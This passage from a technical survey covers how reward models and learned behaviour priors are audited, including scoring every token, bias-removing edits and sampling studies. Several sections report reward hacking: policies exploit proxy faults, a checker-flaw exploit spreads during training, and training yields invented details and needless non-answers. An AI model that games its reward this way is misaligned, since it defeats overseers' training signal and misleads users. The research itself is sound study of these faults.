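| Bad | Bad in the same way | The reward, the reference or the temperature is wrong |
| Bad | Good | The target has a fault that training has not reached |
| Good | Bad | The training procedure is at fault |

A developer who wants to predict what users will see should sample from the trained policy with the settings that users will have. But good samples from the trained policy are weak evidence that the reward is sound. In the policy that settled at 46% and 54%, the implicit rewards of the two answers differ by exactly 1, as the reward model specifies. Every response that this policy generates would suggest that training had succeeded. If the developer then switched to a training method that explored more widely, with the same reward and temperature, the degenerate text could rise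 from almost none of the responses to 42% of them.

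## What has generating high-scoring outputs shown about reward models?

The tilted distribution takes only a few lines of arithmetic when there are three possible answers, but a real reward model can score any text, so researchers have to choose which texts to examine. They have used three procedures, which support different conclusions.

| Procedure | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Sampling from the tilted distribution | How often a fault would appear if training reached its optimum at a given temperature |
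| Searching for extreme scores | That a text with a very high or very low score exists |
| Changing one feature of a given answer | How much the score depends on that feature |

Only sampling from the tilted distribution estimates how often a fault would appear, because that distribution combines the score with the reference policy. A search can find a text that the reference policy would almost never produce. Editing a text shows how a feature affects the score, but not how common the feature is. Most of the evidence so far comes from searches and edits.

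### Scoring every one-word answer

It is possible to score every text that is a single token long, though not every possible text. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of which were among the top twenty on a public leaderboard. Four were built on Google's Gemma 2 language models, which have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and six on Meta's Llama 3 models, which have about 128,000. The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", with two variants for the best and the worst thing.

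Two models from the same developer ranked words differently. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to "love", "felicity", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "blacks" and "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data, because raters often see them in offensive contexts.

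To compare the scores with human opinion, they used a website where some 12,500 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. On average, a reward model and the human ranking put about 65% of pairs in the same order, while two reward models did so for about 78%. People ranked "Black people" at about 203 out of more than 7,300 items, while the reward models' average rank for it was 6,591. The site's users are not a representative sample, but it is hard to attribute such a large gap to who voted.

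Sampling would be a poor way to find this fault. Samples from the tilted distribution show what a reward model encourages, but any group it suppresses is missing from them, and a reader may not notice the absence. An exhaustive ranking also includes the low scores.

In all ten models, most tokens had low scores and a few had much higher ones. For the "greatest" prompt, eight of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. Agreement with people was also weaker for the 100 items that people ranked lowest than for the 100 they ranked highest. Christian and colleagues point out that raters choose the better of two responses and never the worse, which may leave the low end of the scores poorly defined. Errors in low scores matter less for the tilted distribution, because low-scoring texts rarely appear in it unless the reference policy generates them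 often.

Many tokens scored badly on both the "best" and "worst" prompts, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both, so the two sets of scores were not simply opposites. A reward model may therefore score an evasive answer highly whatever the question.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. For "best", this was statistically clear in all ten models, but in only two after adjusting for common words being more positive. For "worst", it was clear in eight even after the adjustment. Any such tendency has a larger effect than it seems to, because the reference policy already favours common words and the tilted distribution multiplies the two preferences together. This counts word frequency twice, much as the image priors with copied histograms counted the preference for small differences twice.

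### Searching for longer answers

One-token answers cannot show whether a reward model gives higher scores to long answers, invented facts or flattery, and many tokens are only fragments of words. To find longer answers that score highly, Christian and colleagues adapted an algorithm that other researchers had designed to find prompts that defeat a language model's safety training. The algorithm starts with any string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the gradient of the score to propose swaps.

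For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model, the search soon found strings that scored far above any sensible word. "LOVE" alone scored 4.6, but "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a full stop after scored 9.4. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 4.9 means people would choose the second answer more than 99% of the time, which is hard to believe. A longer answer to "What is the best thing ever?" scored 9.7 and ended with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!"

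These strings prove that the reward model makes large errors, but they don't show how often. The search also finds only local optima, so failing to find a bad string would not show that none exists.

### Values inherited from the base model

The developer of the "love" and "freedom" models had trained both on the same preference data, so the data could not explain why they differed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the difference in the language models that the reward models were built on. They used psychologists' word lists for two kinds of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships.

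Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The difference was moderate, and even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

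The original language models showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave these words before any preference training. To compare two language models over their whole vocabulary, Christian and colleagues treated one as if reward training had produced it from the other. The implicit reward of a token is then log(q/p), where p is its probability under the starting model and q is its probability under the model treated as trained. Used directly, this measure mostly picks out junk tokens. A token whose probability rises from 10^−12 to 10^−9 has an implicit reward of 6.9, while one that rises from 10% to 50% has only 1.6, even though the first token would practically never appear in the output.

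They therefore weighted the implicit reward by the average of the two probabilities:

½(p + q) × log(q/p).

The junk token now scores about 3 × 10^−9 and the other token 0.48. With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score, a formatting mark had the lowest, and "Love" had the second lowest. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model.

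They also trained their own reward models from a Gemma and a Llama model, using identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. With about 100,000 or more preference pairs, the final gap largely disappeared. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs, and two published reward models from another group differed strikingly after more than 630,000. That group's training method was designed to preserve the original language model's abilities, and it may also have preserved the model's values.

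There is no correct answer to what the greatest thing is, so neither ranking is wrong in itself. But developers use reward models to represent the people who supplied the preferences, and part of this result came from another source. The reference policy can also compound the effect. Suppose it writes "Freedom" three times as often as "Love", and a reward model from the same family scores "Freedom" 1.1 higher. At T = 1, the tilted distribution then contains "Freedom" nine times as often as "Love". The penalty for departing from the reference policy can't correct this, because the reference policy also favors "Freedom".

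### Changing one feature of an answer

One can test whether a score depends on length or confidence by comparing two answers that differ mainly in that respect. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Bias After Another* for five reward models, four recent ones and an older one based on the DeBERTa network. They mostly used questions with known answers to hold correctness fixed.

To test the effect of length, they prepared three solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a short correct one, a long correct one and an incorrect one about as long as the short one. The DeBERTa model was no better than chance at ranking the short correct solution above the incorrect one, but it usually ranked the long correct solution above the incorrect one. Several newer models were more likely to prefer the incorrect solution when the correct one was long. Their developers had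 selected training data to remove a preference for long answers, and had evidently overcorrected.

They then tried a simple correction. They averaged the reward model's internal activations, the lists of numbers from which it computes the score, over answers with the feature and over answers without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. Given the activations h for a new answer, the correction replaces them with

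h − (p·h)p

before the model computes the score. If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), so nothing along that direction can affect the score any more.

| Bias | Finding in the five reward models | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | All five affected, in different directions | Much reduced |
| Overconfidence | All five scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones | Reduced in all five |
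| Position of the right option in a list | All five affected, with deviations of 2 to 28% | Reduced in three |
| Agreement with the user | Wrong suggestions won in 24 to 63% of cases | Also reduced helpful agreement, or had other costs |
| Style of particular language models | Weak correlations with the score, about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 | No simple correction found |

The agreement test used only questions the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user is right, agreement is a sign of a good response, so a direction that represents agreement contains useful information as well as the bias. This probably explains why removing it did harm.

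A similar problem sometimes arose with confidence. Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the highest-scoring statement matched the answer's correctness. The correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model. For the two Llama-based models, which were better calibrated initially, the full correction lowered it from 0.27 to 0.10 and from 0.35 to 0.13.

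Applying all the corrections together lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics question, the length correction raised the share of correct choices only from 62.1% to 62.8%. A bias that is clear in matched pairs may therefore matter little when a reward model chooses among answers that a language model actually writes.

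*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar treatment to formatting. It compared 500 answers with copies that had the same words but no Markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and lists. It identified the ten features most consistently linked to Markdown using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Switching these ten features off in six reward models raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points on the hard part of a benchmark, where models that rely on style do badly.

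These experiments require someone to suspect a feature first. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to propose explanations for why a reward model scored one answer above another. They tested each explanation by adding the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score.

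Explanations from GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, passed both tests 35 to 38% of the time. Those from models that He and colleagues trained on the results of such edits passed 38 to 48% of the time, depending on the reward model and the explainer. The training helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed at least one test. A plausible explanation for a high score is weak evidence until someone edits the answer and scores it again.

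A change can also weaken a preference without reversing it. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures confidence, the Bradley-Terry probability that the better answer wins, for each pair of answers before and after a change such as a typing error in the prompt or a different format. It tests whether the average drop in confidence could be due to chance, and measures the drop's size by dividing it by the standard deviation of the drops. A reward model fails only if the drop is statistically significant and its size exceeds a margin the user sets. With 10,000 pairs, an average drop of 2 percentage points with a standard deviation of 20 would be highly significant but, at 0.1 standard deviations, probably too small for the model to fail.

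Accuracy would miss many such drops. If confidence in the better answer falls from 90% to 60%, the ranking stays the same, but at T = 1 the reward multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by 1.5 instead of 9. But the test covers only the answers that somebody supplied and changed, and it doesn't estimate how often a trained policy would produce a bad one.

### What training did with the scores

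Training a policy against a reward model shows which of the reward model's faults the policy learns to exploit. The standard reference is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used one reward model, the gold model, as a stand-in for true quality and trained a policy against a second, the proxy. As optimisation continued, the proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward eventually fell.

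Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, repeated this kind of experiment with small Qwen and Llama policies and proxies built on both families. For the gold reward, they averaged two larger reward models. This time the gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. To measure how much of the improvement was real, they computed

1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward),

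with both rewards in standard deviations. If the proxy rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1, half of the gain is unsupported. After 600 training steps, the unsupported share was between 41% and 66% in the four combinations of policy and proxy. The gold reward is itself only a learned score, although independent language-model judges agreed with it on about 86% of test pairs.

The policies learned different faults from different proxies. Wang and colleagues asked 300 questions about nonexistent studies, laws, novels and other things, and 300 ordinary factual questions.

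| Policy | Proxy | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (before training) | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

The high rates of invention with the Qwen proxy mostly predated this training. The Llama proxy had a larger effect, making the policies much less likely to invent things but also much less likely to answer questions that have answers. Instead, they typically explained how to look the answer up.

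The scores for answers written before training had already shown some signs of this. On those answers, the Qwen proxy scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty, by 0.46 standard deviations for the Qwen policy and 0.73 for the Llama policy. The Llama proxy did not score invented details higher in the Qwen policy's answers.

By contrast, training hardly changed how often the policies adopted a user's wrong suggestion, and both proxies gave an answer about the same score whether or not it adopted one. This matches the formula for the tilted distribution, in which two answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference policy. If an edit that adds or removes a fault barely changes the reward, training should leave the fault about as common as it was.

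Training can still depart from that prediction. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a program, not a learned reward model, checked a language model's answers. The experiment starts from a model trained on 30% correct answers, 30% answers that exploit a flaw in the checker and 40% that the checker rejects. Correct answers and exploits received the same reward, so in the tilted distribution both shares should grow towards a half as the rejected answers disappear. During reinforcement learning, however, the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell. Sampling from the tilted distribution would not have predicted this fall, because the training caused it.

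Best-of-n selection can also miss reward-model errors that training exposes. Wang and colleagues removed the formatting from their policies' answers and scored them again. In the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy, formatting accounted for 35% of the excess of proxy over gold reward. Selecting the best of up to 256 answers from the untrained policy had produced no such excess. Selection only chooses among answers that the policy already writes, whereas training can make a rare pattern common and then strengthen it further. Formatting also became more common in three published series of language models when developers trained them on preferences.

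### Would anyone see the extreme outputs?

The strings found by searching look nothing like the answers of a working language model. The usual argument that they are still relevant is that training moves the policy towards high scores, so answers that are unrealistic now may become common later. This is a response to the objection that a reward model only has to score realistic answers correctly.

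The tilted distribution makes it possible to say when each side is right. Suppose that an extreme output scores Δ higher than an ordinary answer, but that the reference policy writes it R times less often. The extreme output becomes the more common of the two when exp(Δ/T) exceeds R, that is, when

T < Δ / ln R.

The degenerate text in the three-answer example scores 6 higher than the padded answer and is about 300 times rarer, so it becomes more common than the padded answer once T falls below about 1.05. A string of nonsense is far rarer. If it scores 4.7 higher than a sensible answer and is exp(100) times rarer, it stays less common until T falls below 0.047. The objection therefore holds for nonsense at moderate temperatures, but not for outputs that are merely unusual.

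Temperatures can be very low in practice. For example, Wang and colleagues set the penalty to 0.005. If they measured the training reward in standard deviations, as in their other experiments, an advantage of 0.1 standard deviations would multiply an answer's odds by exp(20), or about 500 million. The tilted distribution would then consist almost entirely of the highest-scoring texts, even if they were strange.

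The faults that Wang and colleagues found were mostly familiar habits, such as bullet points, lists of resources, invented details and evasive answers. Average length rose from 218 to 847 tokens in one combination of policy and proxy. Training evidently stopped far from its optimum. Wang and colleagues credit the penalty with preventing a collapse in gold reward, and a looser penalty did lead to a larger fall. But a penalty of 0.005 is weak, so the levelling-off may be due as much to the limited number of steps. More training, or a method that explores better, could produce stranger outputs.

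Extreme outputs are also useful for repairing a reward model, even if they are rare or their frequency is unknown. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy et al., 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that synthesises hypothetical behaviour and has people judge it before an agent acts. These judgements cover cases that ordinary preference data leave out.

### Sampling the tilted distribution itself

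Very few studies sample faithfully from the tilted distribution of a learned reward model and count the faults, and none of the audits in this section does. The closest work tests samplers. Zhao and colleagues bounded the error of their toxic-story samples to test their sampling method, not the classifier. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) samples from a reference model restricted to answers with a reward of 1, and in some tasks measures how close the samples come to the correct distribution. The reward, which is either 0 or 1, comes from a fixed rule rather than a model of human preferences.

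Counts from trained policies are no substitute, because they also depend on the training method and on when training stopped. Wang and colleagues' figures for invented details also come from only one answer per question, generated by always choosing the most probable next token. The 97% is therefore a share of questions, not the probability that a sampled answer contains an invented detail.

For one-token answers, the tilted distribution can be calculated exactly at any temperature, without a sampler. Christian and colleagues already had the reward of every token, and the only other input is each token's reference probability. The result can differ greatly from a ranking by reward. In the Gemma-based model, "felicity" scored 4.47 and "Love" 4.28. If a reference policy writes "Love" 100,000 times as often as "felicity", "Love" is still about 83,000 times as common in the tilted distribution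 at T = 1, and "felicity" overtakes it only below T = 0.016.

Even an exact calculation of this kind would cover little of what people read. Christian and colleagues found that the tokens fine-tuned language models were most likely to produce in reply to the same prompt included many common words, such as "The" and "A", which usually begin a longer answer. Auditing those longer answers would require a sampler with known accuracy, and thousands of independent samples to put a useful bound on how often a rare fault occurs.

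## What do samples reveal about learned priors over behaviour?

A behaviour prior is a learned distribution over actions or responses before anyone sets a specific task. The reference policy in reward-based training is one example. If it almost never generates a certain response, training will probably not find it either. This dependence on the prior is easier to see in robotics, where a sample is a movement one can watch.

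### Random movements of a robot arm

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. A robot arm that starts with random commands mostly moves through empty space. If it earns a reward only for finishing a task, such as putting a can into a pan, it may never earn one. In *Parrot*, Singh, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a behaviour prior so that the first attempts would be more useful.

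Their data were 50,000 recorded movements of five or six seconds each. The movements came from programs with random elements, not from human demonstrators, and Singh and colleagues kept only those that ended with the arm grasping or rearranging an object. The prior is a function f that turns random noise z into an action, a = f(z; s). Here s is a camera image, a is a list of seven numbers that control the arm and its gripper, and z consists of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Because f can be inverted, the density of any action can be calculated:

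p(a | s) = g(z) × |det(∂z/∂a)|, with z = f⁻¹(a; s).

The function g is the density of the noise, and the determinant corrects for how f stretches some regions and compresses others. Training adjusts f to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

A simpler prior would be a single bell curve fitted to the actions. Suppose that half of the recorded movements reach for an object 10 cm to the left and half for one 10 cm to the right. A bell curve with the same mean and spread is centred between the objects and has a standard deviation of about 10 cm. Only about 19% of its samples end within 2 cm of either object. When Singh and colleagues started from a Gaussian controller fitted to their data, it made progress on only two of their tasks, which they attribute to this limitation.

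For a new task, the controller learns to choose z instead of a. It begins by drawing z at random, so its first attempts are samples from the prior. Singh and colleagues plotted first attempts with and without the prior. With the prior, the arm's movements were much more likely to be ones that would lead to contact with an object, and they were still varied. Singh and colleagues had wanted both properties, but they judged them from the plot and gave no counts.

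The success rate at the start of training measures the samples, and by this measure the prior was not much better than two rival methods. But the rivals stopped improving much earlier. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the fact that f is invertible, which guarantees that some noise value produces any given action. The rival methods lack this guarantee. Comparing samples would not have revealed the advantage, because it concerns actions that the prior seldom produces.

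Even with the guarantee, an action can be too rare to be useful. When Singh and colleagues trained the prior only on grasping, its success on tasks that required putting an object down was close to zero. They suspect this is because the recordings never showed the gripper opening. If opening it requires a noise value more than six standard deviations above zero, a random controller will open it about once in a billion steps. Samples from this prior would have shown sensible reaching and grasping, so to find the fault before training, an auditor would have needed to list letting go among the intended properties.

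### Simulated traffic and recorded traffic

Developers of self-driving cars test their software in simulated traffic, so they need simulated road users that behave like real ones. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark that the self-driving company Waymo launched in 2023, compares such simulations with recordings of real traffic. A simulator receives a map and about one second of recorded traffic, and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The benchmark measures motion (such as speed and acceleration), interaction (such as collisions and the distance to the nearest road user) and use of the map (such as leaving the road). For each measure, it makes a histogram from the simulated futures and calculates how probable the recorded value is under it. The final score is a weighted combination of these results.

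The intended structure is therefore recorded behaviour, measured feature by feature, which is much more specific than "useful movements". The check is also conditional, since each simulation continues a real situation. Each situation happened only once, so the benchmark has to average over many scenes to judge whether a simulator's futures have the right spread. With only 32 futures per scene, the simulator's collision rate in a scene could still be as high as 9% even if none of them contains a collision.

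### What language models write when nobody names a topic

There is no agreed prompt for testing what a language model does in general. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave sixteen open models as little instruction as possible. They wrote 36 prompts that name no topic, six in each of six styles. The prompts include "Actually," and "Let's break this down.", and some are only punctuation. They also left out the chat template, the standard markers that separate a user's words from the model's. Each model wrote 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens, for a total of 256,000 texts. A language model then assigned each text a category and a subcategory, and Kwon and Zou discarded the 3.8% that it failed to label.

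The texts ranged in subject from archaeology to cooking, but the most common kinds of text differed between model families. For GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models, 27.1% of the texts were about programming and 24.6% about mathematics. Llama's texts were most often literary (9.1%), though psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%) were also common. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

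| | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and mathematics together | 51.7% | 19.9% | 22.7% | under 19.9% |
| Religion | under 0.05% | 4.6% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Programming texts rated advanced or expert | 68.2% | 56.4% | 35.7% | 27.6% |

Two more language models labelled a subset of the texts, and all three labellers agreed on the category only 63% of the time. But each put more than half of GPT-OSS's texts in programming or mathematics, so the main contrast does not depend on the labeller. The difficulty ratings are less reliable, because the gap between the families shrank when a second model rated the texts.

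Kwon and Zou compared the families only with one another. They had no intended structure to compare them with, and it is hard to say what share of mathematics would be right. They suggest that the preferences reflect the training data, for example that Qwen's developers used many exam questions. This is plausible, but they did not compare the samples with any training set.

Kwon and Zou counted a text as degenerate if a phrase of at least 10 characters occurred five or more times in a row and the repeated part made up at least 5% of the text. By this definition, 6.8% of all texts were degenerate, with rates ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. In more than 96% of these texts, the repetition continued until the length limit. GPT-OSS mostly repeated formatting marks, while Qwen's repeated passages were longer and often included polite conversational phrases.

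The decoding settings may be partly responsible. Kwon and Zou sampled at temperature 1 but truncated to the top 90%, the same setting that stopped the row of pixels with b = 2.20 from ever changing colour. A language model that has begun to repeat itself can get stuck in the same way. They used this setting throughout, so their figures do not show how often the models would repeat themselves without truncation.

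The repeated passages also included links to personal social media accounts. Kwon and Zou found that most of the links were invalid or invented, but one text from Llama contained links to Facebook and Instagram accounts that could be opened in January 2026. One passage from DeepSeek was formatted like a data set of ChatGPT conversations, with a mathematics question labelled as human and an answer labelled as GPT. The model may have memorised this passage from training data or invented it in the same style, and the sample alone is not enough to tell which.

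### Chaining answers to recover a prior

Neutral prompts show which topics a model writes about, but not its priors about the world, such as how long people usually live. Asking the model directly produces a single answer. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, instead adapted a method that psychologists use to study people's expectations.

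To find a model's prior for men's lifespans, researchers ask it to predict the lifespan of a random man of a given age. If it predicts 78, they draw a new age at random between 1 and 78 and ask again about a man of that age. After enough rounds, the predictions should follow the model's prior.

The reason is that each round is one pass of a Gibbs sampler. Let h be a hypothesis, such as a lifespan, and d the data shown to the model, such as the man's current age. Each round has two steps:

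1. The model draws h from its posterior, p(h | d), which is proportional to p(d | h) p(h).
2. The researchers draw new data d from p(d | h).

Under the usual conditions, the distribution of the pairs (h, d) converges to the joint distribution p(h) p(d | h), and the distribution of h converges to the prior p(h).

An example with two hypotheses, A and B, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the model's prior is 80% for A and 20% for B, and each piece of data points to the true hypothesis 75% of the time. The posterior for A is 92% after data that point to A and 57% after data that point to B. The table shows how often the chain is at A in the long run.

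| How the model answers | Long-run share of A |
|---|---|
| Draws from the correct posterior | 80% |
| Always gives the more probable hypothesis | 100% |
| Draws from a posterior, but treats the data as 95% reliable | 64% |

Only the first row recovers the prior. In the second row, A is the best guess whatever the data, so B never appears. In the third, the model's assumptions about how the data arise differ from the researchers'. All three chains converge, so convergence does not show that a chain has recovered the prior. A language model's conditional answers may not even be consistent with a single joint distribution, as with the language-model Gibbs sampler of Choi and colleagues.

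Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each question, using a version of GPT-4 they later identify as GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024. They chose questions for which psychologists had already estimated human priors with the same method. The questions covered causes and effects, coin flips and six everyday quantities, including film takings, baking times and the lengths of pharaohs' reigns.

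For the everyday quantities, the most common values matched people's, though the shapes of the distributions sometimes differed. The largest difference was for the reigns of pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate and GPT-4 estimated more accurately, so differences from the human priors used for comparison were not always errors. Zhu and Griffiths made these comparisons by eye because the human data were available only as published graphs.

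Zhu and Griffiths tested the priors for causes and effects more directly. In one version, they told GPT-4 how often a gene was active with and without a protein, and asked it to estimate how strongly the protein caused the activity. They then asked for new judgements with different sample sizes and tried to predict them from Bayesian models with different priors. Predictions from the prior recovered from the chains correlated with GPT-4's judgements at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior. When the protein suppressed the gene, the correlations were 0.79 for the recovered prior and 0.72 for the uniform prior, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller average error, at 0.26 against 0.27. The recovered prior thus has some predictive value, but not much more than a uniform prior, which requires no chains.

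The coin-flip result is harder to interpret. GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads, and its estimate set the probability of heads for the next ten flips. Over the twelve rounds, the estimates moved towards 0 and 1, which Zhu and Griffiths take as evidence of a prior that resembles people's. But a model that simply repeated the observed share of heads would produce much the same pattern as one with a strong prior for one-sided coins. If ten flips happened to be all heads, the copying model's estimate would be 1 and every later flip would be heads. Starting from an estimate of one half, it would have a better than even chance of getting stuck at 0 or 1 within twelve rounds.

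Their convergence estimates also need care. They report that the coin chains converged after one round, but the distribution kept spreading afterwards. For the causal chains they used a Mann-Whitney test, which mainly detects whether one set of values tends to be higher than another. If they used it for the coins too, it could easily have missed a distribution that spreads equally in both directions. The chains for film takings took an estimated 11 of the 12 rounds to converge, which leaves only one round to confirm that they had settled.

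Zhu and Griffiths also applied the method to questions with no known human prior. The median predictions were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. At each step, they drew the year of an earlier milestone, such as human-level AI, uniformly between 2024 and GPT-4's previous prediction, then gave GPT-4 that year to get the next prediction. A random man's age can reasonably be treated as a uniform draw from his lifespan, but there is no obvious reason for GPT-4's predictions to reflect the same assumption about the arrival of human-level AI, so these chains probably have the problem in the third row of the table.

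### Distributions that models can state but not sample

Iterated learning requires answers that vary like draws from a posterior. Three studies from 2026 tested whether language models can produce such draws when the prompt asks for them. The researchers chose the target distribution, so the intended structure is known exactly. A program can sample exactly from a language model's own distribution over responses, but that distribution may be far from the one the prompt specifies.

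In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) made 200 separate calls to GPT-4o for each target distribution. When the prompt asked for A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, the model returned A every time. It switched to B when the probabilities were swapped, so the instruction did affect its output. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls.

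Raising the temperature would not fix this. For some targets, the log-probabilities of the two leading answers differed by 14, while a 70/30 split requires a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Reducing the difference from 14 to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2. A temperature of 17 would also make other tokens much more likely, which would probably ruin the text.

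Jang and colleagues measured the error by total variation distance, the 0-to-1 measure that Zhu and Mumford used for histograms. Eight ways of asking for one draw at a time gave average distances between 0.43 and 0.52. Two ways of asking the model to describe the whole distribution in a single response gave 0.03. For comparison, 200 draws from a perfect sampler with five equally likely options have an expected distance of about 0.06.

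The contrast is less surprising given that these prompts contained the target distribution, which the model could copy. Jang and colleagues' test on opinion surveys is more informative because the model had to supply the distribution itself. They took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. In one method, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 invented people with a specified age, sex, race, education, income and party. In the other, it estimated the distribution of answers directly. The distance from the real results was 0.46 for the invented people and 0.22 for the direct estimate.

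Asking the same invented person the same question 50 times showed part of the reason. In 57% of the cases tested, all the answers were the same. Real people who share those six characteristics disagree with one another, so a faithful simulation's answers would vary too.

The gap between stating and sampling widens during the training that turns a language model into an assistant. For OLMo 2, whose developers published every stage of training, the average distance to the target rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after three successive stages. Jang and colleagues also added various fractions of the weight difference between a base model and its tuned successor to the base model, and the error rose with the fraction. But a version of Qwen with much additional training on code and other ordinary text was no worse than its base model. In reward-based training, the reference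 policy has usually been through the first of these stages, so it has already lost some variety before any reward is applied.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found the same kind of failure in Google's Gemini models and give an example in which it does harm. A model guards four servers and inspects one at each request, and the prompt tells it to choose each with equal probability. An attacker who has watched its choices attacks the server it inspects least often, and succeeds with probability 1 − p, where p is the smallest of the four inspection probabilities. With equal probabilities this is 75%, the lowest rate that any guard can achieve. Over 1,024 calls, the choices of three Gemini models would have let the attacker succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time.

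When Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown all its previous answers, it produced random digits in nearly equal numbers, but each digit tended to differ from the ones just before it more often than chance would predict. An auditor would miss this fault in a histogram of the digits but find it by checking successive pairs. Gu and colleagues also report that the strongest models can convert an external random number into a draw from the target distribution. A developer who needs random behaviour can therefore use an ordinary program to supply the randomness.

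Models that sample a distribution badly sometimes can't write down its probabilities either. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested a small Qwen model on standard distributions such as the binomial and the Poisson. For five of six families, it named the family and its parameters correctly at least 90% of the time. But the probabilities it wrote out for five further families were about as wrong as its draws, with a median distance of 0.71 from the target. Naming a distribution, writing down its probabilities and drawing from it are separate abilities, and success at one is weak evidence for the others.

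Arabi and colleagues also trained the model to sample better. For each prompt, it gives a group of answers, and an answer x receives the reward

2 × (target probability of x − share of the other answers equal to x).

If the target is 70% A and 30% B, and a group of 64 answers contains 60 As and 4 Bs, each A receives −0.47 and each B receives +0.50, so training makes B more common. Zhu and colleagues fitted their image models on the same principle.

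On 100 targets from families not seen in training, the model's median error fell from 0.59 to 0.38. These figures exclude the error that a perfect sampler would have with the same number of draws. The improvement was much larger on the kinds of distribution used in training. For a coin that should land heads with probability 0.5%, the model's probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%. Total variation distance can be small even when the frequency of a rare event is badly wrong. Here it is only 0.036, but heads are still eight times as common as they should be.

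These results also weaken the case for iterated learning. If a model gives nearly the same answer each time it is given the same data, its chains behave like the second row of the earlier table. The final histogram can still look like a reasonable prior, because the researchers draw new data at random in every round. Jang and colleagues tested a different version of GPT-4, so their findings do not prove that this happened in Zhu and Griffiths's experiments. Zhu and Griffiths could have tested the assumption of posterior sampling directly by repeating one prompt many times and checking whether the answers varied as much as samples from a posterior should.

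### Does an unusual prompt describe only itself?

A sceptic might reply that nobody uses a language model by typing "Actually," without a chat template, so what follows such a prompt says little about the model in use. The objection can be put exactly. The rate at which a behaviour B appears in an audit is

Σ w(c) p(B | c),

where c is a prompt and w(c) is the share of the audit's samples that start from it. The rate in use has the same form, but with the share of real inputs in place of w(c). If the two sets of prompts barely overlap, the first sum puts almost no constraint on the second.

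Kwon and Zou's experiments support the objection. When they used a neutral prompt with the ordinary chat template, the models often asked what the user wanted to discuss. In another test, fourteen models wrote a metaphor about time. Most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver when the template was used, but without it they also included mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows. The template changed what the models wrote about and how varied their answers were, and most users see only answers written with the template.

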